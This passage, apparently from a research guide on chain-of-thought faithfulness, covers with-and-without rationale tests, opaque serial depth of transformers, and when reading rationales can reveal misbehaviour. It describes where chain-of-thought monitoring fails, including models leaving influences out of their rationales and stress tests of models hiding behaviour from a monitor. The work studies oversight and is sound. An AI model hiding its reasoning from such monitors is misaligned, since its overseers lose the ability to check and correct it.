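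A rationale can accurately describe a decision that the model would have made without it, so finding no difference in a with-and-without comparison does not prove the rationale false. Zaman and Srivastava tested this on questions that a model answered the same way with and without its rationale. They trained the model to unlearn one written step at a time, then had it answer without a rationale. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning one of the steps changed the answer in at least half of the rationales. The direct answer apparently drew on some of the same knowledge that the rationale spelled out. However, the method counts a rationale as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer, which gives long rationales more chances to qualify, and unlearning a step can also damage related knowledge.

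A with-and-without comparison can also miss what rationales contribute during training. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between acting with and without a rationale stayed about the same. But if the rationales in the training examples helped the model learn to act well directly, removing rationales at run time can't reveal that benefit.

If the agent retains its rationales, a claim that the text is mere decoration also has to cover their effect on later steps.

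### "The agent without a rationale shows what the normal agent would have done"

Acting directly is a separate mode, not a first thought that the rationale then confirms or corrects. Some agents have had hardly any practice at it. A model with a thinking switch may have had plenty, on examples chosen for quick replies, and so may have learned different habits for each setting. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore describe their comparison as one between two interfaces, which does not hold the amount of computation fixed.

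An experimenter can look for signs of unfamiliarity in the direct condition, such as invalid commands or odd phrasing. A stronger check would be to give the agent some practice in acting directly. If a few examples closed most of the gap, the original drop was probably due more to unfamiliarity with acting directly than to a need to reason. The practice must be brief, because long training could teach the agent a new skill.

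In whole rollouts, the two versions also stop facing the same decisions. If they choose the same action 90% of the time at each step, the chance that they are still in the same situation at the tenth decision is at most about

$$0.9^9 = 39\%$$

In the other 61% of runs, we can't tell from the direct agent's tenth action what the reasoning agent would have done. Using saved histories avoids this problem for a single decision.

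Even then, a comparison describes rates and not particular cases. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the chances of the right action at one saved decision, with and without a rationale. Among the runs in which the reasoning agent was right, the share that would have gone wrong without the rationale lies between two limits:

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

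With $p_1$ = 0.6 and $p_0$ = 0.5, this share could be anything from 17% to 83%. At the low end, the rationale turned a few failures into successes and caused no failures. At the high end, it produced most of the successes but caused almost as many failures. With $p_1$ = 0.95 and $p_0$ = 0.05, the limits are 95% and 100%. So a claim about an individual run, such as "it would have moved the locked file if it hadn't stopped to think", is safe only when the effect is very large.

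### What necessity tells a reader

The method is also most useful when the effect is very large. If an agent reliably fails at a task without writing and succeeds with it, something in the written step contributed to the success. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish two reasons why a model's reasoning may appear in its rationale: the model may need to write to do the task, or it may merely tend to. They regard the need as the firmer basis for monitoring, since a tendency could disappear with further training or if a model became aware that someone was reading. They also point out that the usual tests of faithfulness do not separate the two. A with-and-without comparison at least tests directly whether the model needs to write.

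*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind preprint, formalizes the need for chain of thought by measuring the limit that a transformer's layers place on sequential steps. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations it can perform between one readable point and the next.

To calculate the depth, they break the network into basic operations that each take at most two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count once. Adding eight numbers therefore has a depth of 3, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two. Their small example has one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer needs a multiplication and an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second needs a multiplication, a sum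 of four numbers and an activation function, for a depth of 4. The output needs a multiplication and a sum of four numbers, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, they find a depth of at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the context adds only 20, so a longer prompt hardly lets the model think for longer. Writing does. A rationale of 500 tokens allows a chain up to 500 times as long, or nearly 6 million operations.

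These figures are upper limits on what the architecture permits. A trained model may manage far fewer useful steps in a row, and a depth of 11,662 doesn't show which tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. The theory also covers only tasks that can't be done in parallel, whereas a network could count 64 switches of a lock in six rounds of pairwise addition. The Qwen models needed to write for the locked-file task, or at least did far better when they wrote, but this was a fact about those models, not a necessary result of transformer depth. Planning is more likely to require writing because, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems have no shallow solution.

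Korbak and colleagues infer what they call the externalized reasoning property from this argument. For hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory, and people can by default understand that writing because the model learned to write from human text. They caution that some of the relevant reasoning may still not appear in the text, and that a rationale for a hard task could contain only the harmless parts of the reasoning. Training that rewards only results could also make the text less readable over time.

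The hint experiments fit this picture because a model can adopt an answer that is already in the prompt without a long chain of reasoning, so it doesn't need to write about it. Omissions are most likely when an influence is simple to act on, such as a preference in an email or a suggestion from a professor. In stress tests that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, models that could do a task well only by writing out their reasoning struggled to do it while hiding their behaviour from a monitor. A rationale is therefore more trustworthy as a record of how an agent worked out a complicated plan than as a record of why it preferred one goal to another.

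This depends on the architecture. Some experimental models pass internal states instead of words from one reasoning step to the next, which multiplies the depth by the number of steps. The calculation also requires judging what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, refines a whole block of text in repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives it a limit 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate passes are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

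In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a Redwood Research preprint, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose counting written tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human text and nobody has since given them another function. By this measure, they find no open-weight model with a chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000, and they would be surprised if a closed model had more than twice that. But they note that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. They think greater depth may be one cause, though the public evidence doesn't settle it. A finding that one model needs to write out its reasoning should therefore be tested again before it is applied to that model's successor.

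### The least evidence for each claim

Every row in this table assumes enough runs for a useful interval and a check for leaked reasoning in the condition without a rationale.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Having a rationale step changes how often this agent succeeds | Paired rollouts with and without the step, on the same tasks and starting states |
| The step makes no difference to success that matters | The same comparison, with the whole interval inside bounds set in advance |
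| The step changes the agent's next action | Saved decision points completed in both ways, compared with repeats of one condition |
| What the rationale says affects the action | The agent's own rationale against a named reference text, with the history fixed |
| The action follows the rationale more than the history | All four combinations of two histories and the rationales written for them |
| The rationale is only commentary | No change in current or later actions after removal, and none after a swap |
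| The rationale reports a particular influence | Adding or removing that influence changes the action, and the rationale says so |
| The rationale reports every important influence | No set of tests is enough; one omitted influence refutes it |
| This agent needs to write to do this task | Failure without writing that persists after practice in acting directly |
| No model of this design could do the task without writing | A proof that the task needs a longer chain of operations than the model's depth allows |
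| The rationale caused the right action in one particular run | Repeated samples at that decision, right almost always with a rationale and almost never without |
| Reading rationales will reveal a given kind of misbehaviour | Evidence that the misbehaviour requires writing, and a test in which the agent tries to hide it from a monitor |
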